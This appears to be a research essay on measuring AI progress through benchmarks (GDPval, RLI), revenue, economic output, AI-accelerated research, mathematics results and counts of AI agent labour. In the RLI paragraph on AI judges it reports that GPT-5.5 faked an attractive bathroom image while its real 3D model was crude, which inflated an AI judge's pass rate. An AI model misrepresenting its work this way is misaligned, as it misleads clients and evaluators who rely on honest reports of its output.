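GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work. It covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take an expert about 7 hours on average. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The graders agree with each other only 71% of the time.

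The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include product designs, animated advertisements and architectural plans, and took the professionals 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI model's work on each project as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

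The table's GDPval scores come from Patwardhan and colleagues, Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Its automation rates come from Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Model | Released | GDPval, wins or ties | RLI, automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% | 2.5% |
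| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 therefore does as well as professionals on most of GDPval and hardly any of the RLI, probably mainly because the two tests involve different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval mostly requires research and writing, delivered as documents and spreadsheets. The RLI's creators needed projects that judges could assess by looking or listening, so it leans towards video, design and 3D models, which AI handles less well. Clients also commissioned most of the RLI's projects for their own purposes, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test.

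The evidence is mixed on whether the greater length of RLI projects is also part of the explanation. Models do worse on longer GDPval tasks, but within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success didn't fall as human working time rose. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. For this reason, the Center concluded that it couldn't calculate meaningful time horizons from the RLI.

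Part of the rise in the automation rate may also come from the extra time and tools that models received. In the earliest RLI tests, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts.

Raw scores on the two tests also exaggerate the difference in how fast models are improving. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the GDPval score rose by 46 points and the RLI automation rate by less than 5, a tenfold difference. On a logit scale, the gains are 2.2 and 1.4. Most of the tenfold difference is because GDPval scores were in the middle of the percentage range, where the same logit gain adds more points, while RLI scores were near the bottom.

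Claude Fable 5 had the highest automation rate in July 2026, at 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. The best system when the test came out in October 2025 automated 6. With only 240 projects, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

GDPval is closer to saturation, and OpenAI left it out of the results it published with GPT-6 Astra. In an independent version, GDPval-AA, an AI judge compares models with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 leads Fable 5 on GDPval-AA by over 100 Elo points, which implies Opus 5 wins about 64% of comparisons between the two. But GDPval-AA contains no human work, so its ratings don't measure how close either model is to a professional.

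AI judges are also risky for absolute scores. When the Center for AI Safety tried one on the RLI, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges are weak at using.

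As with METR's tasks, even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole jobs, because the instructions are complete and nobody has to consult a client or colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham expect that models that saturated these tests would change how people work, with more time spent delegating and checking, but wouldn't be drop-in replacements for employees.

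### What revenue counts

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which is what they would earn in a year if sales continued at their recent rate. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Benjamin Todd put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Professional-grade forecasters known as superforecasters had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. The two companies' combined revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output, which is over $100 trillion a year.

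In September, many outlets had reported $70 billion for OpenAI alone. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic counts them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $30 on to the developer, the developer's revenue is $100 by Anthropic's definition and $30 by the other.

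Either definition can be reasonable, but a chart that switches between them shows growth that never happened. If the switch raises the sales figure from $50 billion to $70 billion, sales appear to grow 40% even if customers have bought nothing more. Comparing OpenAI's sales with Anthropic's, or adding them together, also requires using the same definition for both.

Revenue also depends on how much of an AI company's costs its customers have to cover. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), The Next Web reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors were therefore paying for much of its work, including research on future models. If customers had to cover all of these costs, some would buy less.

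### Why output lags behind ability

Total output reflects the models' abilities less directly than revenue does. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to reorganise and rules had to change. If the law requires a qualified engineer to approve every design, for example, a better design program won't remove the wait for approval.

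The use of AI can change suddenly even when its ability improves gradually. Lewis suggests in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this may have happened in programming. AI agents changed how many programmers work, but earlier models might already have been good enough, with products and habits taking time to catch up.

Bottlenecks can limit the gain even after everyone has adopted AI. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, and AI does 90% of it instantly and at no cost. A person still has to do the remaining 4 hours, so they can complete ten jobs in the time that one used to take. Making the AI even better at its 90% adds nothing. In general, if AI does a share a of the work for free and the rest takes as long as before, output per hour of human work is multiplied by

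1 / (1 − a)

| Share of the job that AI does | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour of human work | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 100× |

Automating the first half of a job only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. Steady progress in automation can therefore have modest economic effects for a long time and then very large ones.

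This calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. In an analysis of 220 GDPval tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 needed about 4.5, which makes the model 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review its work, and 61% of the time the work fell short and the expert had to do the task from scratch. The expected total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

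That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If GPT-5's work had always been good enough, the total would have been 113.5 minutes, which is 3.6 times faster. A better model can't raise the gain much above 3.6 times unless people also check faster or check less.

The effect shrinks again across the whole economy. Suppose a job with a tenfold gain accounts for 5% of all labour, and people want the same mix of goods and services as before. The gain frees 4.5% of the workforce for other work, which raises total output by about 4.7%.

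Falling prices make AI's economic effect harder to measure. In a simple example, people spend $900 on food and $100 on one translation. AI then cuts the price of a translation to $1, and people buy ten. Total spending falls from $1,000 to $910, although people have as much food as before and nine more translations.

Statisticians correct for price changes, but they have to choose which prices to use. At the old prices, output rose from $1,000 to $1,900, or 90%. At the new prices, it rose from $901 to $910, or 1%. The United States uses a geometric average of the two growth factors, which gives 39% growth here. So even "real" output growth depends on a choice of scale when one price collapses.

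Spending can also go up where AI is useful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. GDP can also rise before AI does much useful work, because building data centres counts as output.

### Would GDP move in time?

Some definitions of takeoff still rely on GDP. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 20 years.

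Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to this use of GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argues that people planning for AI should care most about the point of no return, after which they can do little to change the outcome. GDP adds up everything from haircuts to steel, so AI could transform a few strategically important activities while the total hardly changed. The point of no return could then come before growth sped up, and anyone who waited for a four-year doubling before acting would be too late.

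Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI's economic impact would still be below $3 trillion a year when AI became able to disempower humanity. He thought a larger impact was more likely because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do much more than half of them by then. But even $3 trillion would be easy to miss in GDP, because the world economy grows by roughly that much in an ordinary year.

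The case for economic measures is that they track things people experience, such as wages, prices and jobs. They are also harder to fake than test scores. A developer can train a model for a particular test, but a business that keeps paying for the model has its own reasons to check that the model works.

Lewis partly supports this view. He argues that what customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, even if it may not show how much more capable the model is. Most scenarios in which AI transforms the world also involve drastic economic changes along the way. But he cautions that economic figures also conflict, since AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to see.

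Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, a labour ministry should plan around adoption, wages and output, because capabilities would advance much faster than their effects on workers. For the same reason, output would be a poor measure of the models' capabilities, since slow growth could mean that organisations are slow to change.

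## Measuring progress by research output

Organisations that are slow to change limit AI's effect on most of the economy, but the companies that build AI can use a new model as soon as it is ready, including to help build the next one. Research output matters to takeoff in a way that revenue doesn't, because AI that speeds up AI research speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point.

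Faster research doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months, and each round makes research 50% faster. If each round needs 20% more work than the last, the second takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. If each round needs 80% more work, the second takes 14.4 months and the third takes 17.3.

"AI is doing AI research" can refer to four different quantities:

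| Quantity | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Code written per engineer | Whether the code was useful |
| AI's share of the work | Share of research that AI leads | Whether the company gets more done in total |
| Results | Theorems proved, training methods found | How much each result matters |
| Speed of progress | ECI points gained per year | How much of the speed comes from AI |

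### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

The activity figures are the most dramatic. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Kwa (2026) offers a way to convert code into research, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. If code output rises by a factor M, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, each researcher's total output rises by

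U = M^β

This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. If a researcher spends half their time on coding, producing 45 times as much code makes them 45^0.5 = 6.7 times as productive. But research also needs computation for experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, with the same chips, making researchers U times as productive speeds up research by a factor of about U^0.55, which here is 2.8.

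The table shows how the answer changes if the new code is less valuable or coding was a smaller part of the job.

| Assumption | Code, adjusted for value | Output per researcher | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 45× | 6.7× | 2.8× |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 25× | 5.0× | 2.4× |
| Each line is worth a tenth as much | 4.5× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
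| Lines are worth as much, but coding took only a quarter of the time | 45× | 2.6× | 1.7× |

Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 comes from a METR experiment and rests on only the ten developers who finished some tasks with AI and some without. Code can also do something new that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check and building a tool to draw the links between a project's tasks.

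Kwa made his own calculation when Anthropic's figure for code was 8 times, for the second quarter of 2026. He got 2.83 times the output per researcher and 1.77 times the research speed. At 8 times, the result depends little on how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. Output per researcher stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times across a wide range of assumptions. The result is less precise at 45 times, where the same formulas give anything from 3.7 to 12 times the output per researcher over that range, which means research runs 2 to 4 times as fast. The low end would require researchers to spend only about 4% of their time on code.

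### Asking staff and asking models

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median answer among Anthropic's staff was that AI made them 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation, under which Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

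METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In one METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Answers also depend on the wording. In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

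Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a change in how those models apply the term "led" could change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

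Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't show how much faster the company works. Suppose people do 100 tasks a month and Claude does another 35, which is 26% of the total. If Claude's tasks are as useful as the others, the company gets 35% more done. If they are minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is still 26%, but the company gains very little. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made this objection to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, pointing out that having AI changes what work a company does.

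Forecasts based on the share also depend on the scale. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in about November 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points reaches it in about February 2027.

Choosing what to work on may matter more than how much work gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, where Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests Claude's judgement is improving, though choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

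### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR, an outside group, to examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though it does accept free use of companies' models.

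Its conclusion that progress has roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
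| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but that unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, make this hard to believe.

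METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

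From the public evidence alone, I would be unsure whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 2, since reasonable analyses of one index disagree that much. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers, so readers have to place some trust in METR's judgement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access didn't remove the uncertainty.

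Small differences in wording can also matter near a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

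If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra works backwards from overall progress:

1. Effective compute grows through better methods and through more training compute. If each contributed half of the old growth, and training compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
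2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, its gain has to be the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining it for several months raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times, and Kwa's formula gave 6.7 times from the code figures, so the estimates are within a factor of two of each other. I wouldn't treat this as strong confirmation, because both calculations rest on guesses about how labour and other inputs combine.

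### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

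This is consistent with both Anthropic's 26% and METR's estimate of a doubling. The simplest reason is that they describe different companies, which may use AI differently. The 26% is also a share of work, which can rise a lot before total progress speeds up noticeably. A real but modest speed-up, such as 1.2 times, could easily look like a steady line on a noisy index.

The comparison point also matters, because AI can make progress faster than it would otherwise have been without making it faster than last year. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of last year's pace. If AI makes research 25% faster, progress continues at last year's pace, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A chart of capability would then show no acceleration even though AI contributed a fifth of the progress.

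That could reconcile Google DeepMind's finding with a later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Or he may have seen newer evidence or used the term loosely.

### A wave of solved problems in mathematics

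Research output is more public in mathematics. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* found that some AI results matched discoveries in professional journals but that none was a world-beating breakthrough. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1939.

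By early December, AI had helped produce many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

A sudden rise in solved problems doesn't require a sudden rise in ability. Suppose the difficulty of 100 famous problems follows a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and AI's ability rises by 3 every six months:

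| Time | AI's ability | Problems within reach | Added in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | 0 | – |
| 6 months | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 months | 19 | 31 | 29 |
| 18 months | 22 | 84 | 53 |

I picked these numbers to resemble the real count, so they show only that steady progress could produce it. A jump in ability could produce the same count. To tell the two apart, researchers could run older models on a fixed set of problems of varied difficulty, with the same budget for every model. If ability rose steadily, models should solve the easier problems first, and older models should sometimes solve a hard problem or get partway through it. If ability jumped, one new model should do much better than the one before it on both easy and hard problems.

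Comparisons of research output have to hold the budget fixed, because a jump in output may come from more effort rather than greater ability. Slashdot, quoting Forbes, reports that OpenAI put the cost of results on ten longstanding problems at $2,000, or $200 each. At that price, a company can afford to attempt thousands of problems it would previously have left alone.

The order of events suggests a steady rise. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier and nearly matched the best high-school competitors in 2025, before they began solving open problems on their own. The best ECI score also stayed close to its trend until at least June 2026. A sudden jump in AI's ability to find counterexamples looks unlikely. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples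 made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Rapid progress in mathematics also needn't mean equally rapid progress in AI research, because testing a new training method, unlike writing a proof, requires experiments on scarce chips.

### Problems with counting results

Plain counts treat all results as equal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many other theorems assume, adds one to the count, and so does an answer that only a few specialists wanted. Suppose a famous conjecture is worth 100 points and an ordinary open problem 10. If researchers solve ten ordinary problems one year, then one famous conjecture and two ordinary problems the next, the count falls from ten to three even though the total value rises from 100 to 120.

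djbinder's ranking in effect weights problems by mentions, which favours famous problems, but fame is only a rough guide to importance or difficulty. If a ranking is made after the fact and includes papers about the solution, solving a problem also pushes it up the list. Companies are even more selective in their announcements, because they rarely disclose how many problems the model tried, and solving ten out of 12 is a very different achievement from solving ten out of 5,000.

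The date a list marks a problem as solved can also mislead. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems that Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. From October 2025, according to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 more to "solved", mostly by searching the literature for lost solutions. Finding those solutions is useful, but counting them as new mathematics would exaggerate AI's ability to solve open problems.

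Some research results take much longer to check than others. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the Jacobian result by the morning after an Anthropic employee announced it. OpenAI's ten results came with proofs that a computer can check. Referees can take months to check a long proof in ordinary prose, and confirming that a training method works at large scale may require an expensive training run. A chart of confirmed results therefore over-represents fields where checking is quick, and it may be incomplete for the most recent months.

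Companies also decide when to publish. If a model finds one result a month for ten months and its developer releases them together, the public record shows a sudden jump even though the research progressed steadily. Developers have a commercial reason not to publish AI research at all, since publishing a better training method helps competitors. The results that matter most for takeoff are therefore among the least likely to appear in a public count.

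## Counting the best system or all AI labour

An AI company can speed up its research by building a better model or by running more copies of the one it has. Most charts of AI capability show only best-system quality, which is how capable the best AI system is. Total AI cognitive labour is the amount of useful thinking that all running AI systems do together. It depends on the number of chips and what people use them for, as well as on how capable the systems are, so it can grow at a very different rate from best-system quality.

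Total labour is roughly a product of four factors:

L = N × s × h × q

N is the number of copies running, s is how fast each works relative to a person, and h is the number of hours each runs per week divided by the hours in a working week. q is the value of an hour of a copy's work, measured at human speed, relative to an hour of a professional's work.

Suppose 10 million copies run around the clock at 5 times human speed. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours. If q is 1, the copies do the work of 10 million × 5 × 4.2 = 210 million full-time employees. They do the work of 21 million if q is 0.1, and 2.1 million if q is 0.01.

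People can count or estimate N, s and h, but they disagree about q, partly because it varies so much between jobs. A model that translates a letter as well as a professional may still fail to meet an employer's standard on other work. All six models in Hong's tests at Epoch AI failed to meet that standard. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than experts on GDPval tasks, but the experts had to check its work and redo a lot of it. Setting s at 90 and q at 1 would include the work they had to redo.

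*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once, assumes that each AI is as productive as a typical American worker. It compares adding 100 million such AIs to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The comparison gives a useful sense of scale, but it does not estimate q.

### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

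| Form of superintelligence | What it is | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster | s |
| Collective | Many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing system | N |
| Quality | A system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter | Best-system quality, and with it q |

Bostrom thought any one of these could eventually build the other two. But a quality superintelligence might directly solve problems that are practically out of reach for the others.

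Speed and numbers aren't interchangeable, although the formula treats them as if they were. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of work at human speed, 100 of which have to happen one after another. N × s is 100 both for a hundred copies at human speed and for one copy that works 100 times as fast. The hundred copies can share the other 900 hours, so they finish in 109 hours, while the single fast copy finishes in 10 hours.

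The same chips can also run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and generation speed. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measures it on real hardware by replaying the work of coding agents and finding how many a system can serve at several required speeds, from 20 to 180 tokens per second for each agent. A claim that a data centre can run a million agents therefore means little unless it states their speed.

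### Estimating the number of copies

Each time a language model writes a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes up about 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read that much in just under a thousandth of a second. Each read produces one token if the rack is running one copy of the model, or 800 tokens if it is running 800 copies. Running many copies together therefore takes much less chip time per copy. But the chips also have to read each copy's record of the text so far, so fewer copies fit when they work on long documents or large programs.

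Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce this way. Its researchers adjusted their calculation to match 111 real tests, which cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000 at short input lengths. A count of copies follows from their figures:

1. Chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.
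2. Throughput. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, and each request had 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, they could write about 6 billion output tokens a second.
3. Copies. At 35 tokens a second each, that is enough for 6 billion ÷ 35, or about 170 million copies.
4. Tokens per day of work. In 24 hours the racks would write about 520 trillion tokens. If a day's work takes 1 million output tokens, which is roughly what Meta's employees used per day on average, the racks could do 520 million days' work every day.

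Other reasonable inputs change the answer a thousandfold. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Copies | Days' work per day, at 1 million tokens each | At 25 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.7 billion | 69 million |
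| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 520 million | 21 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 43 million | 1.7 million |

Coding agents often work with long inputs, so the bottom row may be closest to the work that matters for AI research. The last two columns also assume that the tokens an employee uses today would be enough to do the job without the employee, who currently still works alongside the AI.

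Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead project future AI labour. They use projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027, then multiply by the number of agents per chip. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, there could be 1.9 billion agents, which Epoch AI describes as the upper bound. Li and Bye count only hours and note that the quality of the work varies.

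Prices are one way to value those hours. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, Li and Bye's main estimate would imply $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in yearly revenue. If leading developers' revenue continues its recent fivefold growth, however, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell the same capacity for $1 trillion, developers would have to cut the average price to 19–38% of today's. So the market value of an agent's hour may fall as the number of hours rises, even if the agents are as good as before.

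These totals are for the whole world, but a developer that keeps its best model to itself can run only as many copies as its own chips allow. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, which was about 17 times as much as two years before. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top companies. If the model's parameters leaked, the number of copies would be limited by the world's chips rather than the developer's.

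### Why capacity grew faster than computing power

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) found that the computing power of AI chips sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown only 2.6-fold.

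Each unit of computing power could support about 77% more agents than a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6), mainly because of newer chips. Running an agent is often limited by how fast chips can read from memory, not by how fast they calculate, and Epoch AI finds that the total memory speed of AI chips has grown 4.1 times a year. Li (2026) therefore compares chips by their memory, calculating speed and connections to other chips in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

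Demand may be growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI projected that capacity for a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, while several rough indicators suggested that demand was growing about tenfold a year.

More computing capacity doesn't guarantee more finished work, because models now use more of it per task. Toby Ord notes that over the seven years METR's time horizons cover, models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, though efficiency also improved enormously. If capacity grows 4.6-fold while the computation needed per task quadruples, the number of tasks rises by only 15%. Some of the improvement in the best systems has therefore used computation that could have run more copies.

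### What more copies buy

Even when total labour does rise, ten times as many workers rarely get ten times as much done. They duplicate each other's efforts, wait for each other and have to coordinate. Economists often represent this with an exponent λ between 0 and 1:

effective input = L^λ

The table shows, for different values of λ, how much a 4.6-fold rise in labour increases effective input and how much labour is needed to increase it tenfold.

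| λ | Effective input from 4.6 times the labour | Labour needed for 10 times the effective input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6× | 10× |
| 0.75 | 3.1× | 22× |
| 0.5 | 2.1× | 100× |
| 0.25 | 1.5× | 10,000× |

λ can overstate how much extra copies help with a problem that no copy can solve alone. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 460. If each copy's chance is zero, 460 copies do no better than one, unless they can split the problem into parts that a single copy can manage. A person or a computer also has to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, but one good business plan may go unnoticed among 459 bad ones.

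Attempts by copies of one model aren't really independent either. Two models might each succeed half the time on a test. If one has an even chance on every task, ten attempts at each task would solve about 99.9% of them. If the other always solves the same half, ten attempts would still solve only 50%. METR's data look closer to the second case, since a model's repeated attempts at the same task usually all ended the same way.

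Teams of agents can divide the work instead of repeating it. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes a team that used roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent and scored 90% higher on an internal test of research questions. An exponent of 0.5 would give a similar gain, but a test score doesn't measure effective input, and looking things up is unusually easy to divide.

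*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) shows that the benefit of adding agents depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models and team structures on comparable budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A λ above zero cannot describe the planning result, because extra agents lowered the output.

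OpenAI's use of agents shows how fast labour can grow inside one company. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that its researchers' agent use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* puts typical use at around $600 a day per researcher. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, relays an OpenAI figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour day a researcher works. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night. Three monthly doublings would multiply the labour by 8 and, at an exponent of 0.5, the effective input by 2.8. However, spending and hours are inputs, so they don't measure how much the agents accomplished.

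### A projection of total research effort

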